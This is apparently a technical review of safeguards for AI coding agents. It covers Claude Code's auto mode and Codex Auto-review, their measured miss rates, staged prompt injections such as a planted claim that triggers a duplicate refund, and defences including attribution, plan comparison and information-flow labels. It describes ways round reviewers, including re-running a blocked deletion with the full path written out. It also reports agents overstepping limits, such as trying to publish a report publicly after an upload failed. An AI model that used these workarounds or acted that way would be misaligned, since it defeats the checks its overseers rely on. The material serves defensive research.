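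Anthropic withholds tool outputs from the classifier because injected instructions enter through them. Text planted in a web page can influence the agent but can't reach the classifier directly. The classifier can usually judge an action without the outputs, because an action such as sending secrets to an unknown address goes beyond what the user asked for, whatever prompted it.

The agent's own prose is a separate risk, because an agent trying to finish its task might argue that the user had implicitly approved a deletion. When Anthropic gave the classifier both the prose and the tool outputs, the classifier did worse on a set of real oversteps. Anthropic's explanation is that a shorter transcript is easier to read and contains less of the agent's framing. A version that received only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions users had plainly asked for.

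The drawback of this design is that the classifier often can't determine where a detail came from. If the agent cancels job abc123 and the user never mentioned that ID, the agent may have looked it up or made it up. The classifier also can't judge some harmless commands. For example, the current version blocks a forced deletion if the target is a variable that isn't defined in the text the classifier receives. The agent can clear the block by repeating the command with the full path written out.

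Anthropic has since given the classifier more context. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and shared the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier information on whether a repository is public, what state its files are in and which data may go where. The miss rate over all of Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never received, the classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Claude Code itself collects the repository facts, so this context doesn't depend on the agent's account of events.

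The classifier now also receives the rules file, which is a less reliable source because a line planted there could reach both the classifier and the agent.

The user's messages strongly influence which calls the classifier allows. For *Ajar* (2026), a study of how much access agent defences leave open, researchers had to prompt Claude Code to propose particular calls. When they put the instruction in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call they presented, so they moved it to the system prompt for the actual test. This fits a design that treats the user as the source of permission. Pasting a stranger's bug report into the chat may therefore be risky, since the classifier may treat the text as the user's own.

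Auto-review should block, among other things, actions that follow untrusted content against the user's wishes. Codex's fuller transcript helps because it includes that content, so the reviewer can trace an action back to it. Auto mode's classifier can only detect that the action doesn't fit the request. However, the fuller transcript also exposes Codex's reviewer to planted text and the agent's explanations. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, but they don't say whether tool outputs were responsible, so their report doesn't establish that the longer transcript was the cause.

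Anthropic's comparison of transcripts is the most direct evidence on the question, but it measured overstepping rather than injection, and Anthropic published no figures for it. Attack trials on the two complete products can't answer the question either, because the products also differ in their agents and other safeguards.

### The error rates that Anthropic and OpenAI report

Anthropic measured auto mode in March 2026, when the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

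| Test set | Error measured | After stage one | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real oversteps | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic exfiltration attempts | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Stage two can release an action that stage one has flagged, but it can't catch one that stage one has let through, so it reduces false alarms but increases misses. If nearly all of the 10,000 calls were harmless, stage one flagged about 850 of them and stage two released about 810 of those. Stage two also raised the share of real oversteps missed from 6.6% to 17%.

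The 17% miss rate represents nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample may also make the classifier look better than it is. It includes only oversteps that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used this set when it tuned stage one.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly counted something the user said as permission. A user who says "clean up the PR" has not asked for a force-push, which overwrites the history on the server. In the current version, the user has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" is not enough unless the user also names the branch. Each approval normally covers one action.

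The classifier also applies restrictions stated in the conversation, such as "don't push", even where the default rules would allow a push. But it looks for them in the conversation each time, so a restriction can be lost when Claude Code condenses a long session. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any restriction that has to hold.

Denials on live traffic are little evidence of accuracy, because false positives also produce them. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, included a denial, and takes this as evidence that auto mode works. If a session contained about 26 reviewed actions, a false-positive rate of 0.4% would produce the same share even if no denial were correct.

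Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of Auto-review covering 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 ran inside the sandbox without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Manual approval would have interrupted someone for all 720 actions.

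Auto-review approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved themselves. Its false-positive rate is therefore 0.9% only if the users were right to approve every one. That rate is also not comparable with auto mode's 0.4%, because the two products send different actions to review.

OpenAI measured recall on synthetic cases because dangerous actions are too rare in its own traffic. Auto-review denied 99.3% of actions that resulted from injections, but this figure covers only remote code execution, theft of secrets and uploads to outside services. Recall was 90.2% when destructive deletion and data tampering were included. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the missed cases got through mainly because they weren't serious enough to deny, and that researchers often agreed with those decisions. Part of the drop may therefore reflect how OpenAI labelled the cases.

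Auto-review's recall was 90.3% on synthetic oversteps and 96.1% on the hard version of MonitoringBench, a set of recorded agent runs. However, a MonitoringBench run counted as caught if the reviewer would have rejected any action in it, which is easier than blocking the particular action that does the damage. OpenAI gives no sample sizes for these tests, so the uncertainty in the rates is unknown. The rates also don't cover harm done inside the sandbox, which Auto-review doesn't check.

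### Deliberately ambiguous requests

An independent test of auto mode produced much worse results. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AmPermBench, a benchmark of 128 requests in which the user's goal was clear but the target, the extent of the change or the level of risk was not. The requests cover four kinds of maintenance work: cleaning up branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting build files. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the dangerous actions (95% confidence interval: 73.8% to 87.4%).

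BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a summary of the study, gives the total numbers of correct and incorrect decisions. These totals, combined with the rates that Ji and colleagues report, yield the following breakdown of the 253 actions.

| | Dangerous, blocked | Dangerous, allowed | Safe, blocked | Safe, allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to the classifier (160) | 27 | 64 | 22 | 47 |
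| File edits that skipped it (93) | 0 | 51 | 0 | 42 |

Auto mode allowed all file edits in the project folder without review, and these made up 36.8% of the actions. It missed dangerous actions most often when the task was deleting build files, where it missed 92.9% of them. In those tasks, the agent often lacked the usual command-line tool and instead edited the files that record the system's state. The test setup is partly responsible for the missing tool, but agents in real projects also look for workarounds when a tool is unavailable.

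Among the 160 actions that the classifier did judge, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. The unreviewed edits therefore explain only part of the difference from Anthropic's 17%. Chance doesn't explain the rest, since the plausible range for Anthropic's figure ends at 30%.

The two miss rates differ because the tests contain different cases. Anthropic collected oversteps from ordinary work, and some clearly went beyond anything the user had said. Ji and colleagues wrote every request so that the limits of the user's permission were unclear, and Anthropic had already identified judging those limits as the main source of misses. A miss rate depends heavily on how many such cases a test includes, so both figures can be right. Ji and colleagues also attribute the difference to a fundamentally different workload.

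A team can take the 81% as a reason to be careful with vague instructions, but not as a forecast for all its work. It was measured on the classifier of early April 2026, before Anthropic changed the model and added context. The figure is also uncertain because another Claude model assigned the labels, with some checking by people.

The errors suggest that auto mode partly reacts to how dangerous a command looks. According to BestHub, auto mode as a whole, including the file edits it never reviewed, missed 94.4% of dangerous actions targeting a single object and 77.6% of those targeting a broad group. In settings described as high-risk, false positives rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. But how dangerous a command looks doesn't determine whether the user authorised it.

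### The same operation with and without permission

*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the operation fixed and changes only the evidence of permission. Its benchmark, AuthorizationPairs, places each of 50 operations in four contexts, two lawful and two forbidden. For example, a refund is lawful under an active delegation and forbidden once someone has revoked that delegation. A reviewer that always approves or always refuses gets half of the contexts wrong.

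Jing and colleagues tested eight reviewer configurations built on open models, using 80 lawful and 80 forbidden contexts. Qwen3.5-27B with reasoning turned on and gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI model that applies a written policy, got all 160 right. Qwen3Guard, which looks for harmful content, let through 72 of the 80 forbidden operations, which shows that a content filter is a poor substitute for a permission check.

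They also found that a reviewer can appear safe because it is broken. In one set-up, the small model Qwen3.5-9B had to give the policy's requirements, its findings and the supporting evidence along with its decision. None of the 80 forbidden operations ran, but the model had correctly denied only 22 of them. In the other 58 cases, its reply didn't fit the required format, and the program blocked any operation without a readable verdict. The same failures blocked lawful operations too, so only 10 of those 80 ran.

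Jing and colleagues then kept the prompt and forced the model's output into a fixed format. The number of lawful operations that ran rose to 71, and still no forbidden operations ran. In repeated runs, the fixed format made every verdict readable, but the reviewers still made mistakes. Qwen3.5-9B let through up to six forbidden operations, and the larger Qwen3.5-27B, this time run without reasoning, refused five or six lawful ones. A team that counts only blocked attacks would not notice the broken format, so it also has to count unreadable verdicts and lawful actions that went ahead.

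Jing and colleagues tested whether a second reviewer would catch the remaining errors. They used 1,215 requests from public examples of two access-control systems, and each system's own software supplied the correct answers. An action went ahead only if every reviewer approved it.

| Reviewers | Wrong approvals, out of 448 | Lawful requests approved, out of 767 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 261 | 656 |
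| Qwen3.5-27B | 1 | 757 |
| Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B | 1 | 648 |
| Qwen3.5-27B and gpt-oss-safeguard | 0 | 586 |

Adding gpt-oss-safeguard to Qwen3.5-27B removed its one wrong approval, which had let the owner of a document view the whole folder around it, but also vetoed 171 lawful requests. With this mix of requests, the second reviewer is worthwhile only if a wrong approval does more than 171 times as much harm as a wrong refusal. That may be true of deleting a production database but hardly of an ordinary download. For a team that starts with Qwen3.5-9B, adding the larger model is a much better trade-off, since it removes 260 wrong approvals and blocks only eight lawful requests, though the larger model does even better by itself.

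A second layer of review can make a system stricter or more lenient, depending on how the decisions are combined. Auto mode blocks an action only if both of its stages favour blocking, so the second stage reduces false alarms but adds misses. When every reviewer has to approve an action, an extra reviewer has the opposite effect.

These results come from single decisions in which the evidence of permission was written out for the reviewer. A coding agent's reviewer often has to find that evidence in a long conversation, so even a perfect score here doesn't guarantee good decisions in a coding session.

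### After a denial

When an action is blocked, Claude Code and Codex both return the refusal to the agent and let it continue, because ending the task at every block would make long sessions impractical even with a low false-positive rate. In Claude Code, the refusal usually names the rule that applied, such as data exfiltration. Codex passes on the reviewer's reasoning. Both instruct the agent to look for a safer way and not to work around the block.

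That instruction is necessary because agents tend to treat an obstacle as a technical problem. In one case at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do. After a false alarm, an agent often needs just one extra attempt. OpenAI found that Codex reached an acceptable solution by itself after more than half of the denials it received.

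Retries also give a harmful action more chances to get through, so an agent shouldn't have unlimited attempts. If a reviewer missed 17% of dangerous requests independently each time, the probability that at least one of three attempts would succeed is 1 − 0.83³, or 43%. For 20 attempts, it is 98%. Real attempts are not independent, since a reviewer is likely to judge similar requests alike, so these figures probably overstate the risk.

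Claude Code's auto mode goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and resumes once the user approves an action. In the version of Codex that OpenAI documented in May 2026, the agent's current turn ends after three denials in a row or ten among the last 50 reviews. Either limit can also stop an agent that is doing nothing wrong, if its reviewer lacks some fact about the company's systems.

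Claude Code has nobody to ask during an unattended run. In March, it ended such a run when the run reached the limit on blocked actions. The current version blocks the action but lets the agent keep working. This keeps a few false alarms from ending a long overnight job, but it also removes the automatic stop.

Users can overrule some denials. In Codex, a user can pick a recent denial and approve one retry of that exact action. The retry goes back to the reviewer with a note of the user's approval, but the reviewer can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. Claude Code also lists recently blocked actions. Anthropic designed its classifier never to approve certain actions, such as sending code or secrets to an outside service, so a user who wants one has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

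Both products treat a missing verdict differently from a refusal. When the reviewer returns no verdict, Claude Code denies the action so that it doesn't run unreviewed, and can end the turn after ten such responses in a row. Codex reports a timeout separately and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove an action unsafe. This distinction can keep the agent from abandoning a sound approach, and it lets a team notice when its reviewer has stopped working.

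### When one agent hands work to another

On larger jobs, the main agent often starts subagents to do parts of the work. This causes a problem for a reviewer that relies on the user's messages, because the task the main agent gives a subagent takes the place of a user's message. If the main agent has decided by itself to delete something, the subagent's reviewer would treat the deletion as the user's request.

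Auto mode checks the task before the subagent starts, when it can still compare the task with the user's real request. While the subagent works, each of its actions goes through the same steps as the main agent's. Claude Code ignores any looser permissions in the subagent's own settings. Anthropic's current version also reviews messages that agents send each other while they work.

A harmless task can still go wrong if the subagent reads an injected instruction along the way. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews its actions and final report before the main agent reads the report. If the classifier flags something, Claude Code still delivers the report but puts a warning at the top. If the main agent doesn't heed the warning, the classifier can still block the main agent's next action.

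## Tracing an action back to the text that caused it

An action can look ordinary even though the agent took it only because of planted text it read several steps earlier. *Blocking at the Boundary* (Liu, Han et al., 2026) describes an agent that checks a shop's refunds against its orders and payments. In the normal run, the agent issues two refunds that the shop owes and notes that a third customer already has the money. In the attacked run, the response to the first refund includes a false statement that the third customer's money never arrived. The agent finds that the order, amount and recipient match genuine records, and sends that customer another $3,612.59. Its final report is otherwise complete and lists the payment as a correction.

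Nothing in the refund call looks wrong. The user wanted refunds, the tool is the right one and the amount is genuine. A reviewer that never reads tool outputs, such as the one in Claude Code's auto mode, never sees the false statement. An input screen reads the statement, but before anyone can tell what the agent will do with it. To catch the extra refund, a monitor has to connect it to the sentence that prompted it.

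Liu and colleagues call this a staged injection. The planted text fits the particular task, takes effect over at least two connected steps, and lets the agent continue its job. They collected 479 such attacks on Claude Code and Codex. About 87% took three or more steps, and in 81% of the runs the agent still completed everything the user asked for. They kept only attacks that worked, so the collection shows that staged injections are possible but not how often they succeed.

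There are three main ways to find the text that caused an action. Attribution starts from the action and searches for that text. Comparison checks the action against a plan or a second run that leaves out part of the input. Information-flow tracking labels data as it arrives and enforces rules on where it may go.

### Searching earlier outputs

ActGuard, a system from Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *ActGuard*, begins with the agent's choice of tool.

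1. Whenever the agent requests a tool call, it also names one to three tools it is likely to need next. The agent may still use other tools.
2. ActGuard compares the next call with that list.
3. If the tool is not on the list, ActGuard divides the earlier tool outputs into short passages and picks the five most relevant to the call. It hides each one in turn and measures how much the choice of tool depended on it.
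4. If the tool is on the list, an attacker may still have changed a detail, such as an address, link or command. ActGuard searches the earlier outputs for the passages that supplied those details.
5. A second model reads the selected passages and the text around them, together with the user's request and the proposed action. It decides which passages contain injected instructions.
6. ActGuard masks those passages, and the agent chooses its action again. The new action goes through the same check.

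The measurement in step 3 compares the tool that the agent chose with the most plausible tool on the list. For tools whose names are a single token, the score of a passage is:

Δ = log(P(chosen) ÷ P(chosen, passage hidden)) − log(P(expected) ÷ P(expected, passage hidden))

Suppose the agent was expected to read a file but tries to send an email instead. With the full history, the probability of sending is 0.6 and the probability of reading is 0.3. With one passage hidden, these change to 0.1 and 0.8. The score is then log(6) − log(0.375), or about 2.8, which means the passage made sending the email much more likely relative to reading the file. ActGuard forwards any passage with a score above zero. A small open model supplies the probabilities, so the method also works when the agent runs on a commercial model that does not expose them.

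Wang and colleagues tested ActGuard on AgentDyn, a benchmark of long tasks in shopping, daily life and GitHub, some of which include legitimate instructions from third parties. ActGuard reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 51.1% to 2.1%. Under attack, the agent completed 47.5% of the users' tasks, up from 35.4% with no defence. Token use rose by about a quarter, and the time per task doubled to 106 seconds.

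When Wang and colleagues removed the search for the source of each detail, the success rate of attacks on the daily-life tasks rose from 3.0% to 24.5%. Many attacks evidently keep the expected tool and change only what it does. ActGuard might still miss the extra refund, because its second model looks for injected instructions and the planted text in that case was a false statement of fact.

### Asking what supplied each part of an action

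Many requests require the agent to find the details in what it reads. If a user asks an agent to pay the latest electricity bill, the agent has to get the amount and account number from the bill. Weng, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *ARGUS* that a rule allowing the payment tool can't catch a false account number. A rule against following any outside text would prevent the agent from carrying out a user's request to do what Alice asked in her email.

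ARGUS, a system from Weng and colleagues, keeps a graph of which texts led to which actions. When the agent reads something new, a model marks each passage as benign or anomalous, depending on whether it fits the task and earlier evidence supports it. Before the agent takes an action that changes something, ARGUS traces each detail of the action back through the graph. If a detail depends on an anomalous passage, ARGUS checks whether the benign passages alone would support the same value. It also checks the action against three limits it derived from the user's request at the start. In their own test of 320 attacks, the attack success rate fell from 28.8% to 3.8%, while the share of attack-free tasks completed fell from 92.5% to 87.5%.

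Path-Aligned Attribution (PAA), which Liu and colleagues propose, adds a distinction between supplying a value and guiding a decision. An agent that copies an amount from a payment record is using the record as data. If a note in that record convinces the agent that it owes somebody a refund, the note has influenced the decision as well. PAA examines the refund call as follows:

1. A program lists every text available to the agent and marks those that an attacker could have influenced. Only the system prompt and the user's request count as out of reach.
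2. A model extracts what the user asked for and which records the user told the agent to rely on.
3. The model splits the refund call into six elements. For each one, it quotes the passage that supplied the value and any passage that guided the decision. One element is the claim that the earlier refund never arrived. Both of its quotations lead to the planted statement, which the agent had repeated in a message of its own.
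4. The model judges whether the request justifies this use of the statement, whether the statement changes the action in a way that matters, and whether other evidence contradicts it. The request doesn't justify it, and the payment record lists the order as refunded.
5. The program checks that the quoted passages exist, then blocks the call.

PAA blocks an action only if all of these conditions hold for the same element:

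attacker could influence the source, and the task doesn't justify the use, and the effect is material, and (the source has no authority to guide the decision, or verified evidence contradicts it)

The two legitimate refunds also rely on records that an attacker could have changed, but they pass because the task calls for them and the records agree. The other conditions are essential. When Liu and colleagues blocked every action that depended on a source an attacker could reach, they stopped 84–100% of the harmless actions.

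### What attribution catches and what it blocks by mistake

Liu and colleagues paired each of the 479 attacked runs with a normal run of the same task. From these pairs they extracted 3,112 consequential actions, meaning those that change lasting state, affect another system, send information out or deliver a result. Of these, 1,140 advanced an attack. For each one, the monitor received the history up to that point and had to allow or block the action.

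Each cell below gives recall first, then the false-positive rate.

| Agent, and model that checked its actions | PAA, all actions | ARGUS, all actions | PAA, tool calls only | ARGUS, tool calls only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 | 86.1% / 6.0% | 44.1% / 32.5% | 86.9% / 7.0% | 75.4% / 48.1% |
| Codex, Claude Sonnet 5 | 86.0% / 7.7% | 47.3% / 15.8% | 87.5% / 7.1% | 77.8% / 20.0% |
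| Claude Code, GPT-5.5 | 88.9% / 21.9% | 52.6% / 43.3% | 91.4% / 18.5% | 89.9% / 64.0% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 67.9% / 14.0% | 55.0% / 30.6% | 77.3% / 14.5% | 90.4% / 38.7% |

With Claude Sonnet 5, PAA caught about 86% of the harmful actions and wrongly flagged 6–8% of the harmless ones, while ARGUS caught 44–47% and wrongly flagged 16–33%. These figures cover all actions, which puts ARGUS at a disadvantage because it doesn't check final messages to the user, and Liu and colleagues counted all 958 of those as allowed. On tool calls alone, ARGUS caught 75–78% of the harmful calls but also blocked 20–48% of the harmless ones. With GPT-5.5 on Codex, ARGUS caught more harmful calls than PAA but raised many more false alarms.

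ARGUS did far better in Weng and colleagues' test, but that test measured how many attacks succeeded over a whole run, and it used different attacks and a different model. In both studies, the researchers designed both the benchmark and the system that scored best on it. PAA therefore needs an independent test before a team relies on its figures.

False blocks also add up over a long session. If each harmless action has a 6% chance of being blocked and errors are independent, a session with 50 such actions has about a 95% chance of at least one false block (1 − 0.94⁵⁰), and three on average. The rate would have to be about 1.4% for an even chance of none. Real errors probably cluster in certain tasks, which would leave more sessions without a false block. Read-only actions don't count toward the 50, and the normal runs in the benchmark contained only about three consequential actions each.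 When Liu and colleagues replayed those runs with Claude Sonnet 5's decisions, PAA interrupted 5–7% of the runs it could have interrupted midway and withheld a finished result in 8–14% of all normal runs. A long coding session with many file edits would be closer to the 50-action case.

Some of the false positives depend on how "harmless" is defined. In one group of Codex tasks, the user had forbidden new files but the agent's installed instructions required one. PAA blocked some of these actions because of the conflict. The benchmark counted those blocks as false positives because there was no attack. Without that group, the false-positive rate on Codex drops from 7.7% to 5.6%.

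PAA did worse on code review, the scenario closest to everyday software work. With Claude Sonnet 5, it caught 78% of Claude Code's harmful actions and 71% of Codex's. With GPT-5.5, it caught only 33% of Codex's. In many of the misses, the model rated the planted text's effect as minor. In others, it failed to connect a final message with a report that the attack had already corrupted.

PAA needed three or four model requests per action and read 64,000–71,000 tokens. Planted text could mislead its models, as it could any judge. The check on quotations prevents the models from citing a passage that doesn't exist, but they can still misjudge a real one. Liu and colleagues did not test attacks aimed at the monitor itself. PAA can also miss a false statement that looks like ordinary data if nothing else in the record contradicts it.

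### Comparing the action with a plan or a second run

Comparing an agent's actions with a plan based on the user's request can detect outside influence without finding the passage responsible. *PlanGuard* (Gong and Deng, 2026) gives a separate model the request and the list of tools, but nothing the agent reads later, and has it list the actions the request should require. The system allows actions that match this plan exactly and blocks calls to tools that aren't in it. If the tool matches but the details differ, another model checks whether the difference is harmless, such as "lastweek" in place of "last_week".

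Gong and Deng tested PlanGuard on 1,054 cases from the InjecAgent benchmark. They told the agent to obey any command in a tool output, so that its caution wouldn't hide weaknesses in the defence. Attacks succeeded in 72.8% of cases without PlanGuard and in none with it. The false-positive rate was 1.5%, compared with 27–38% without the model that examines differing details.

InjecAgent's cases start with a tool response already filled in, so an agent has little opportunity to change course. Longer tasks are harder to plan. On AgentDyn, Wang and colleagues found that a complete plan made at the start matched the agent's actual course only 10–16% of the time, even without an attack. ActGuard's short list of likely next tools matched 59–72% of the time. A coding agent that has to find the cause of a bug can rarely name beforehand every command it will need.

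Gong and Deng also acknowledge that their planner can't verify details that the request leaves to outside text. If the user asks the agent to pay the bill in an email, the plan shows that a payment is expected, but not how much or to whom. The extra refund would be harder to catch for the same reason, since refunds were part of the job.

*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) removes the user's request and checks whether the agent's next action changes. An agent under an attacker's control no longer acts on what the user wanted, so its next action should stay much the same without the request.

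1. Before each action, MELON gives the same model all the tool outputs so far. It replaces the user's request with a neutral one, which asks the model to summarise the content and carry out any instructions in it.
2. MELON records every tool call that the model makes in this second run.
3. It compares the real agent's proposed call with all the recorded calls, including those from earlier steps, since the real agent may finish some of the user's work before it turns to the attacker's.
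4. If any two calls are similar enough, MELON stops the agent.

MELON and CheckTool both test whether a text triggers a tool call. CheckTool reacts to every trigger, but MELON reacts only if the real agent is about to make a similar call, so an injection that the agent ignores doesn't interrupt the task. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, MELON reduced the success rate of the strongest attack from 51.0% to 1.0%. It also reduced the share of tasks completed without an attack from 80.4% to 68.0% and roughly doubled the number of model calls.

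MELON raised false alarms in nine of AgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks. In all nine, the user had asked the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues argue that these alarms point to a real risk, but coding agents receive requests like "fix the bug in this issue" all the time. When Weng and colleagues tested MELON on tasks that depended on what the agent read, only 1.6% of attacks succeeded, but MELON blocked at least one action in 35% of the attack-free tasks.

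MELON compares only tool calls, so it can't catch an injection that works through the agent's reply to the user. It would probably also miss the extra refund, because that decision depended on both the user's request and the planted statement, and a run without the request might never produce it.

### Labelling data by trust and confidentiality

Attribution and comparison both rely on a model's judgement at some point. Information-flow tracking instead attaches labels to data and uses ordinary software to enforce rules based on those labels. FIDES, the system presented in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), uses a trust label to record whether data comes from a trusted source and a confidentiality label to record who may read it.

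When the agent combines data, the labels combine too. The result is untrusted if any part is untrusted, and only people allowed to read every part may read the result. For example, if Ana, Ben and Cleo may read one document and Ben, Cleo and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cleo may read a text that draws on both.

FIDES can then enforce two rules:

- **Trust rule:** the agent may take a consequential action only if the decision to take it and all its details come from trusted sources.
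- **Confidentiality rule:** the agent may send data only to recipients who are all allowed to read it.

Suppose a coding agent tries to make a network request that sends a password from a configuration file to an address from a public issue. The team wrote the file, so the password is trusted, and only the team may read it. Anyone could have written the issue, so the address is untrusted, and anyone may read it. Because the request combines the two, it is untrusted and only the team may read it. The trust rule blocks the request because of the address, and the confidentiality rule blocks it because whoever controls the address isn't on the team.

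| What the agent sends | Where it sends it | Trust rule | Confidentiality rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The password | Address from the public issue | Blocks | Blocks |
| A line from the public README | Address from the public issue | Blocks | Allows |
| The password | Outside address that the user typed | Allows | Blocks |
| The password | The team's own server, named by the user | Allows | Allows |

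Neither rule requires anyone to recognise an attack. Even if the issue is a sincere bug report, the software would still stop the password from going to the address in it. In the third case, a team could apply only the trust rule and treat the user's instruction as permission.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

The table covers the case where the model choosing the actions has not read the issue. Once the model reads it, nobody can tell which words influenced its later choices, so FIDES has to mark everything the model produces afterwards as untrusted. The trust rule would then block all four requests, including the one to the team's own server.

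FIDES avoids this by storing such text in a variable whose contents the planning model doesn't receive. If the user asks the agent to send the latest three emails in a Slack message, the planning model can request the emails and pass the variable to the Slack tool without reading them. If the user wants a summary, a separate, quarantined model reads the emails and puts the summary in another variable. That model has no tools, so an injection in the emails can distort the summary but can't start a new action.

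Sometimes the planner needs to know what a text contains before it can choose its next step. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to a fixed form, such as yes or no. A yes-or-no answer carries only one bit of information, which a team may decide is too little to be dangerous. A free-text answer keeps its untrusted label.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates the two roles more strictly. According to *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), CaMeL's planner never receives any tool output, while a quarantined model reads the outputs but makes no decisions. The planner writes its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python, and CaMeL checks each tool call based on where its data came from. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that these checks can stop a leak that a sandbox would miss, since a sandbox that permits email can't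 distinguish a normal message from one containing secrets. But some features of Python make it hard to prove how information moves through a program, so the paper recommends a language designed for security.

### What flow tracking guarantees and what it costs

FIDES guarantees a property called explicit secrecy, which means that an agent's actions can't copy secret data to where an outsider can observe it. If two situations differ only in their secret data and the agent takes the same series of actions in both, everything an outsider can observe in the places those actions write to must be identical. This holds however persuasive an injection is, provided that the labels are correct and the software enforces the rules.

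The guarantee doesn't cover what an observer can infer from which tools the agent calls, or from timing. To prevent inferences from tool calls, a system would essentially have to stop the agent from writing anything public after reading anything private. Costa and colleagues consider that too restrictive.

With suitable rules, FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo. With the rules enforced, it also completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner on GPT-4o and 16% more on o1, a reasoning model. With the rules turned off, its extra machinery reduced the number of completed tasks by 6.3%. Hiding text selectively therefore lets the agent complete some tasks that strict rules would otherwise block.

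The loss of speed and usefulness can be much greater when a task depends on untrusted text. When Wang and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDyn, no attack succeeded, but CaMeL also completed none of the users' tasks under attack. It took 212 seconds per task, compared with 54 seconds for an agent with no defence. The researchers have a competing system, so their result may understate what a carefully adapted version of CaMeL could do. They attribute the result to AgentDyn's tasks, which require the agent to change course in response to what it reads. A system with strict limits on execution can't easily allow that. Fixing a bug from a stranger's report also requires the agent to change course in this way.

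Even correct labels don't show whether a permitted action is sensible or a statement is true. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* distinguishes injections that give the agent a different task from those that feed it false answers while it works on the right one. CaMeL's separation is well suited to stopping injections that change the task, because the planner fixes the steps before any untrusted text is read. False answers are harder to stop because they can arrive in data the task needs.

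The labels also depend on how the team ranks its data by sensitivity and which sources it trusts. A planted line in a rules file gets labeled as trusted if the team trusts the whole file. In the refund case, the false statement arrived in a response from the payment tool. The trust rule allows the extra refund if the shop labels those responses as trusted, but if the shop labels them as untrusted, the rule also blocks legitimate refunds that depend on them. PAA could distinguish the extra refund from the other two because it compared the statement with the payment record.

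## What people catch when asked to approve actions

The shop's owner might have stopped the extra refund at once by remembering that the customer already had the money. Coding agents can draw on this kind of knowledge by asking a person before acting. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that in Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. This only helps if people read the requests and can tell from them what the actions would do.

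### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic published a direct test of this in August 2026, when it announced auto mode as the default for several Claude Code plans. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic also tested auto mode's classifier on the same commands.

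The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89.0%). Both rejected the same 137 commands and allowed the same 110. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused six that the classifier allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
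| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the classifier and the tester to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, six more than the 937 the classifier caught alone. Testers refused 5% of the commands that the classifier allowed and 15% of those it blocked, so the commands that got past the classifier were also harder for people to catch.

Some systems let the user decide whether to allow an action that a classifier has blocked. This calls for caution, because the table shows that testers approved 800 of the 937 blocked commands when they saw them as ordinary approval prompts. A clear warning would probably have lowered that number, but the study didn't test one.

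Testers also refused a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the decline, although testers who click quickly may also be more likely to reach 50 prompts. Fatigue can't fully explain why testers approved dangerous commands, because they approved about five out of six even early in a session.

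Anthropic was testing its own product, and it doesn't report how often the testers or the classifier refused harmless commands in this study. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and developers who could lose their own database might read more carefully. The commands also didn't come from live injections. A real attacker would try to make the action look like part of the task, which would probably make it harder for both people and the classifier to catch. The 89% applies to clearly dangerous commands, and auto mode did far worse on Ji and colleagues' deliberately ambiguous requests. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval prompts, but points out that it still missed 11% and wants more independent confirmation.

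### Plain descriptions and a short session

People did much better in an independent study with an easier set-up. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. Each request described the action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. People who had to decide on every action refused 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task and allowed 94.1% of those it required.

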